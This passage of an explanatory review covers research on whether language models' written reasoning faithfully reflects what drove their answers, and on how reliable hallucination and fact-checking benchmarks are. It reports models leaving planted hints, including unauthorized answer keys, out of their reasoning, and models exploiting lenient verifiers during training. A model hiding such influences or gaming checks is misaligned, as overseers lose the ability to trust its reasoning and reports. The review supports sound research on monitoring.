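On the easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer with or without its reasoning. The LogiQA result shows that reasoning can influence answers without making them much more accurate. The scores for inserted mistakes may be slightly low, because another model wrote the mistakes and up to a fifth of them were implausible.

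The model was no more accurate with dots in place of its reasoning than when it answered directly, so extra computing time alone does not explain why reasoning helps. Rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, which is evidence against information being hidden in the phrasing. But this model's reasoning averaged four sentences, and these two results may not hold for today's reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens.

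Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models often relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They describe the larger model's reasoning as less faithful, but a model that can already answer correctly without reasoning seldom needs to change its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a follow-up paper, makes the same objection.

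An experiment in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) supports the link between task difficulty and reliance on the written steps. Jia and Mu took questions that the small model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The final answer was then wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics (GSM8K), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

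The kinds of error differed between these sets, so Jia and Mu also ran matched comparisons. Numerical errors led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a BIG-Bench Hard arithmetic task. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error, which seems too strong. Difficulty clearly matters, but so does the kind of error, since errors in words had led to wrong answers in only 19% to 24% of cases on the three computational tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, which include this one.

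When the model recovered from an error, it was hard to tell whether it had ignored the error or corrected it. A model judge classified anywhere from 4% to 89% of these cases as ignoring the error, depending on the instructions it was given. This matters because a model that notices a mistake and corrects it is using its written reasoning, whereas one that ignores the mistake may not be.

Other studies estimate when a model settles on its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. This probability often jumped in a single step and then stayed high. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS settled early on MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, but needed their reasoning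 for harder science questions.

Steps written after that point did not produce the answer, but some may still have served as a check. If the model had found a mistake while calculating the runners' speeds, it might have changed its answer. The probability stays flat both when a check finds no mistake and when a step does nothing.

### Planting a hint

A hint test changes the question and lets the model write its own reasoning. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave a model worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The model then chose A more often on new questions, but its written reasoning justified those answers in other ways and did not mention the pattern.

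Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint:

acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers switched to the hint

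Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) also reports that in the Anthropic team's work, training that rewarded right answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions and 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer, which was always wrong, in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the Anthropic team's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and the grading may also have differed.

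The choice of grading method alone can change the rates substantially. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent only the rest to model judges.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrases first |
|---|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation, you selected B" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
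| "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the hint is a professor's opinion, the model discloses it almost always by one method and about half the time by the other. The reasoning usually names the professor, so the rate depends on whether a mention counts as disclosure. Young did not have people label the cases, so there is no independent standard for choosing between the methods.

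Someone who sees only the final reply learns much less. In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 93% and 0%.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each cue was a user's preference, such as for liberal or conservative views. It appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and either as a plain summary or as raw emails and notes from which the model had to infer the preference.

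A model can mention a preference without disclosing that it is tailoring its answer to it, so a mention alone did not count as disclosure. By this standard, all 15 models disclosed the tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between user and tool cues was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for one OLMo model.

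These rates probably make the reasoning look less faithful than it is. Answers matched the preference in only 43% to 58% of cases. Each preference had two sides, so a model that ignored the cue could match it about half the time and would have no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had not committed to a side without the cue, which reduces but does not remove this problem. The comparison between tools and users is more reliable because the cue was worded the same way in both.

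Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gave the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether bridge A is older than bridge B and when asked whether B is older than A. If it argues differently each time, its arguments probably did not determine the answers.

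### Is an unmentioned hint an omission?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. No short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful by the hint test in every setting. Yet when they replaced that reasoning with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. In those cases, the reasoning affected the answer even though it omitted the hint.

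Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for a Gemma model, but below 50% for two Llama models. They take the increase with more samples as a sign of omission. But a 13% chance per sample gives an 89% chance of at least one mention in 16 independent samples (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user normally sees only one sample. For hints in metadata or visual marks, taking more samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

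Their argument shows that "unfaithful" is too broad a label. A hint may change the reasoning, and so the answer, without the text mentioning the hint. Whether this omission is harmless depends on what the reader needs. The doctor in the earlier example would still mistake a repetition of their own suspicion for independent support.

An unchanged answer is open to a similar dispute. A model may both recall that the bridge opened in 1931 and calculate the date by adding two years to 1929. If a tester deletes the sum, the model can still answer from memory, even if the sum contributed to its original answer. Jia and Mu cite a 2024 study that found such parallel routes inside a model, one following the written steps and another taking a shortcut. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays a broader objection that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent,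 not how the model works internally. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to determine the model's real reasoning.

Researchers can avoid relying on text alone by training the model to forget the content of a step and checking whether its answer changes, though the training may alter other things too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared forgetting tests with tests that edit the text and found the two related but asymmetric, so a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

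### Easy hints and hard ones

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the usual hints are too easy, because a model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down. It therefore gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. Some clues required a calculation that the models could not do without writing it out.

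METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 passes this test, even if it claims to have seen the sum in a dream. It would fail a test that requires it to mention the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found three that plausibly failed its test.

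A model judge given the problem, the reasoning and the reply, but not the clue, also detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs without a clue. Even for the easiest clues, it detected 99% of the runs in which a model had used them.

This is strong evidence that reasoning can be informative without being complete, but the setting favored this result. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, and it notes that the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. Detection is probably also easier on a hard mathematics problem, where a right answer without a derivation leaves an obvious gap, than on a recalled date or a medical opinion, where no derivation is expected.

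METR's results are compatible with the low acknowledgment rates because a model has to write out a calculation it cannot do without written steps, but it can follow a professor's opinion without mentioning it. The written steps are therefore better evidence of how a model solved a problem that is hard for it than of why it chose its answer to a simple question.

### One answer or an average

An acknowledgment rate covers only answers that switched to a planted hint, and most prompts contain none, so a rate of 75% does not mean that a given answer has a 25% chance of resting on unfaithful reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for training models to explain themselves that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Rates from hint tests are still useful for comparing models tested with the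 same hints and judge.

Even in a hint test, one switched answer is weak evidence that the hint caused the switch. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked three small models each question 200 to 500 times with and without a hint from a professor, a friend or the user's dog. On average, the hints raised the log-odds of the suggested answer, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), by about the same amount whatever its initial probability *p*, except when *p* was near 0 or 1.

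If a hint raises the log-odds of an answer by 1, an answer that the model gives 10% of the time rises to 23%. Of every 23 answers that match the hint, about 10 would have appeared without it. The hint did not influence those 10, so there was no influence for the written reasoning to mention. A test that runs the model once with the hint and once without cannot identify them.

A larger effect is stronger evidence about what caused an individual response. Karvonen and colleagues investigated why Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original names therefore very probably contributed to any given one of the 26 mistakes, and an explanation that left them out would omit a main cause.

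To use this check, someone must suspect the right cause and be able to rerun the model. A reader with a single answer usually has only the text. If the written reasoning mentions a professor's opinion, the reader has good reason to discount the model's agreement with the professor, but the lack of any mention of outside influence is not good evidence that there was none.

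## Do scores for claim and reasoning tests hold outside their benchmarks?

Scores often do not hold outside their benchmarks. One probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on the dataset it was trained for and 0.51 on another. Training a checker on planted errors raised its accuracy by 27 percentage points on other planted errors and by about 6 on real ones. Some high scores had little to do with hallucination, because the length or wording of an answer revealed its label.

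### Wrong labels

A fact-checking benchmark contains claims, source texts and human verdicts on whether each text supports its claim. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked the verdicts on 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks. Four language models judged every claim. If a model disagreed with the human verdict and three model judges approved its reasoning, two of the researchers examined the claim.

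They examined 344 claims this way. The benchmark's label was wrong for 117 and the model was wrong for 68. The other 159 were ambiguous, including one that depended on knowing that "Red Devils" means Manchester United. Most of the wrong labels marked a supported claim as unsupported. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of checkers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

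| Checker | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

The corrected ranking is probably biased too. Seo and colleagues re-examined only labels that at least one of four language models had disputed, so every correction moved a label towards a language model's verdict, and wrong labels that all four models agreed with stayed in. They left those four models out of the ranking, but similar models may still benefit. Label errors can clearly decide a lead of a few points, but it is less clear that o1 is better than MiniCheck. These checkers are now old, but 11 of the 14 datasets come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection that *What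 Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) still uses.

Labels are even less certain when a test has to mark where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov scored each human annotator as they would a detector, against the majority of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.29 when the marked stretches had to match exactly and 0.65 when shared characters counted. A detector that scores 0.29 on exact matches may therefore be as good as a person. Belikova and Rykov propose giving full credit to any flagged stretch that lies inside a marked one, but a detector could then get full credit by flagging one character of each error.

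### Word overlap and answer length

To evaluate a test of uncertainty, researchers need to know which of the model's answers were right. Many have used ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference by the longest series of words that both contain in the same order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in answer + words in reference)

A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if its word-overlap score is below 0.3. The score is twice the number of words the answer shares with the reference, divided by the total number of words in both. If the reference is "1931" and the model answers "The Eastmere bridge opened in 1931", the score is 2 × 1 ÷ (6 + 1), or 0.29, so the rule rejects a correct answer. If the reference is "It opened in 1931", the false answer "It opened in 1913" shares three words with it, scores 0.75 and passes.

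*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this ROUGE-L rule with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, using answers from the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. People checked 200 answers, deliberately including cases where the two methods disagreed. They found that 74% of the answers GPT-4o-mini marked wrong were wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE-L marked wrong. Both figures would probably be higher on ordinary answers, where the two methods agree more often.

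Replacing ROUGE-L with the judge changed the apparent quality of several detectors. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on one set of questions. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but relative to the original score the drop is about 31%. Semantic entropy changed less. Its average over three sets of questions rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral.

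Wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones, so the paper evaluates answer length as a detector. The table gives average AUROCs, computed with the judge's labels, for models given five example answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore (spread of hidden states across samples) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
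| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |

The paper's claim that length can "rival or exceed" semantic entropy is slightly too strong, since length does a little worse on average for both models. But a detector that beats length by only 0.02 adds very little, given that it has to compare ten answers. Length also distorts the ROUGE-L labels, because answers of more than 100 tokens nearly always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. Repeating the content of Mistral's answers four times raised an AUROC measured with ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964 without changing the facts in the answers.

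### What a benchmark gives away

HaluEval, a popular benchmark, pairs correct answers with false ones written by ChatGPT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that simply comparing the wording of the false and reference answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on it. This comparison can't serve as a detector because it needs the reference answer. But in their version of the benchmark, the prompt contained both answers, so a probe could pick up the same clue from the hidden states.

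Some benchmark results are hard to interpret. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval questions, while no test based on sampling exceeded 0.55 on any dataset. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, so the probes may have learned its wording. The sampling tests may have been unable to tell right answers from false ones, because they measure how much the model's own answers to a question vary. If a benchmark supplies one right and one false answer to each question, both get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

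RAGTruth avoids this problem because models wrote its answers freely from source documents, and people then marked the errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods on it, and all scored between 0.43 and 0.57. On HaluBench, another set of freely written answers, two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, while methods that learn without labels stayed near chance.

RAGTruth has a different weakness. It combines three tasks with very different base rates of hallucination, as Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the texts written from structured data contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that flagged every text written from structured data, and nothing else, had an AUROC of 0.712.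 ReDeEP, a published detector that uses the model's internal states, scored 0.732 overall but only 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on texts from structured data. Someone checking only summaries needs the score for summaries rather than the overall score.

*Grounding Probes* (2026), however, reports 0.894 on RAGTruth for probes that read the hidden states of a second model, which did not write the answer. The average over the three tasks is 0.859, so differing base rates explain only a small part of the score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have got a conflicting result because they had little training data. They used 500 RAGTruth answers and kept a fifth for testing, which left about 400 to train a probe with thousands of inputs.

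### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers often plant errors because natural ones are rare. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) gives this reason for making 667 faulty examples from 312 sound ones. Planted errors also come with exact labels, but may differ from the errors that people or models make naturally.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite sentences in human reviews of machine learning papers so that the reviews misdescribed the papers. They then trained other models to detect the changes. Separately, two experts read 1,161 real reviews and found 20 that misdescribed the paper.

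| Detector | Faulty reviews flagged, of 20 | Sound reviews flagged, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained detector had an F1 of 0.86 on planted errors, but its 7% precision on real reviews gives an F1 of about 0.14. Nearly all of that drop comes from the smaller share of faulty reviews in the real set. About half of the reviews in the planted test were faulty. If half of the real reviews were also faulty, the detector would have an F1 of 0.90 at the same recall and false positive rate. In this sense, its performance did carry over to natural errors.

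Training helped much less on real reviews than on planted errors. On planted errors, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 63% to 90%, though the 90% is for a version trained on reviews from the same conference, which inflates the figure somewhat. On real reviews, the average of its accuracies on faulty and sound reviews rose only from 83% to 89%. Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, raised 3 false alarms, while the trained model raised 252. A developer who saw only the planted results would have wrongly expected a small trained model to beat any untrained one. The difference between finding 17 and finding all 20 faulty reviews could easily be chance, but the difference in false alarms could not.

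Lin and colleagues found that reviewers often quote exaggerated claims from the paper under review, and the detector treats the exaggeration as the reviewer's own. This probably explains many of the false alarms. Their planted test also used only reviews that agreed well with the final assessment of the paper, so its sound reviews may have had unusually few flaws.

Scores also depend on the mix of errors in a benchmark. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted three kinds of error in reasoning about images and asked six models to find them. Individual models detected 70–94% of contradictions, 50–88% of invented details and 30–68% of omissions. A judge that catches 80% of contradictions and 40% of omissions would have 72% recall on a benchmark with four contradictions for every omission, but 48% on one with four omissions for every contradiction.

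Other studies disagree on whether results on planted errors carry over to natural ones. *HalOmi* (2023) compared detectors on ordinary machine translations and on translations from a deliberately disturbed model, and concluded that findings from the disturbed model probably do not transfer. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025), a method for finding false steps still outperformed a simpler one when the mistakes were Qwen3-4B's own. Planted errors can be enough to show which of two methods is better, but they are a poor basis for predicting an error rate in use.

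### New subjects and other models' text

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. A simple linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and the four other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. These results are for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran newer tests, but they trained a probe for each dataset, so their results don't show whether today's probes transfer better.

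Entailment models and other ready-made verifiers can fail in the same way. Four of them were close to chance at identifying faulty reviews when tested on Lin and colleagues' planted errors. These verifiers learned mostly from short general texts, whereas a review mixes opinions with claims about a long technical paper. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* lists a small verifier's typical mistakes, including accepting a claim because it shares words with the source and failing to combine facts from several sentences. Both mistakes would matter more in a long paper than in a short passage.

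Step checkers lose accuracy on harder problems. The best trained checker scored half as high on Pandit and colleagues' olympiad proofs as on ProcessBench. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), checkers trained on one style of solution also do worse on another. Llama models, for example, tend to write a few structured steps, while Qwen models tend to write longer, more exploratory ones. One type of checker lost up to 7% of its accuracy when a different model wrote the solutions.

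A judge that is sensitive to style might favour text from its own model family, though Lin and colleagues' results give little sign of this. Their detector was a version of Qwen3-32B trained on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted, and its F1 changed by at most about two percentage points when Mistral or Llama inserted the errors instead. But humans wrote most of the text in those reviews, and a trained detector may behave differently from a chatbot that grades whole answers. A direct test would have judges from several families grade the same answers from all of those families, with human verdicts as the standard.

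### Does the judge check the steps?

The evidence is better for another bias, approving reasoning because its final answer is right. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared two trained step checkers' scores with human ratings of the steps and found that the scores depended mainly on the final answer. Such a checker would look accurate on easy problems, where right answers mostly follow sound steps, but fail on the cases where people need it.

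*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a way to test a judge for this. Take a correct solution to the earlier railing problem, whose answer is 17 days, and edit it in one of three ways:

- Delete the last quarter of the reasoning but keep "17 days" at the end. The answer is still right, so a judge that rejects the solution must have looked at the reasoning.
- Change only the final answer to 18 days. The reasoning now contradicts the answer.
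- Change 17 to 18 everywhere. The solution is now consistent but wrong, and a judge that accepts it more often than the second version is rewarding consistency.

Anyone can run this test on a new judge before relying on it, since the edits need no human labels.

### Training a model to pass a test

Seo and colleagues note that developers use fact verifiers as rewards in training. The model therefore learns to write whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right and pass, 20% are wrong and fail, and 10% are wrong but pass. The verifier catches two thirds of the errors, so its recall is 67%. Now suppose training turns half of the failing answers into right answers and the other half into errors that pass. All answers now pass, but only 80% are right. The model has improved, but the unchanged verifier's recall has dropped to zero.

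These numbers are invented, but choosing among finished answers has a similar effect. When Gao and colleagues kept the ChatGPT answer with the best citation score, human evaluation confirmed only about half of the gain. In the experiments described earlier, models exploited lenient verifiers in the same way during training.

One countermeasure is to reward the reasoning steps as well as the answer. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), adding step checks to a reward for right answers reduced shortcuts and structural errors, and made the model more reliable on problems beyond those it had trained on. The paper recommends this only if the step checks are high quality. A checker that mainly follows the final answer would add little, because the model is already rewarded for the answer. It also seems sensible to keep a second test, based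 on different evidence, out of training, so that a rise in only the first test's score gives a warning.

### Using several tests together

*Grounding Probes* reports that a blended score beat the probe alone on RAGTruth, with an average AUROC of 0.901 against 0.859 across the three tasks. For two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of answers, the probe's F1 was 0.40 and the blend's was between 0.56 and 0.58. Combining evidence can therefore help, but an average doesn't show which errors the blend caught and the probe missed.

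How much a combination helps depends on the rule and on whether the tests make the same mistakes. Suppose two tests have a recall of 70% and 60%, each wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and 200 of 10,000 claims are false. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Rule | False claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 140 | 490 | 22% |
| Flag if either test does | 176 | about 956 | 16% |
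| Flag only if both do | 84 | about 25 | 77% |

Two tests that both rely on variation in a model's answers will miss the same errors when the model repeats them consistently, so flagging an answer when either test detects a problem would catch fewer than 176 errors. A test of variation and a comparison with a source are more likely to fail on different claims.

Lin and colleagues suggest using their trained detector as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. The detector flagged all 20 faulty reviews, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17 of them. If Opus read only the reviews the detector flagged and gave the same verdicts as before, it would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161 and still catch those 17, with at most three false alarms. To find the other three faulty reviews, a person would have to check about 250 reviews that the detector flagged and Opus did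 not.
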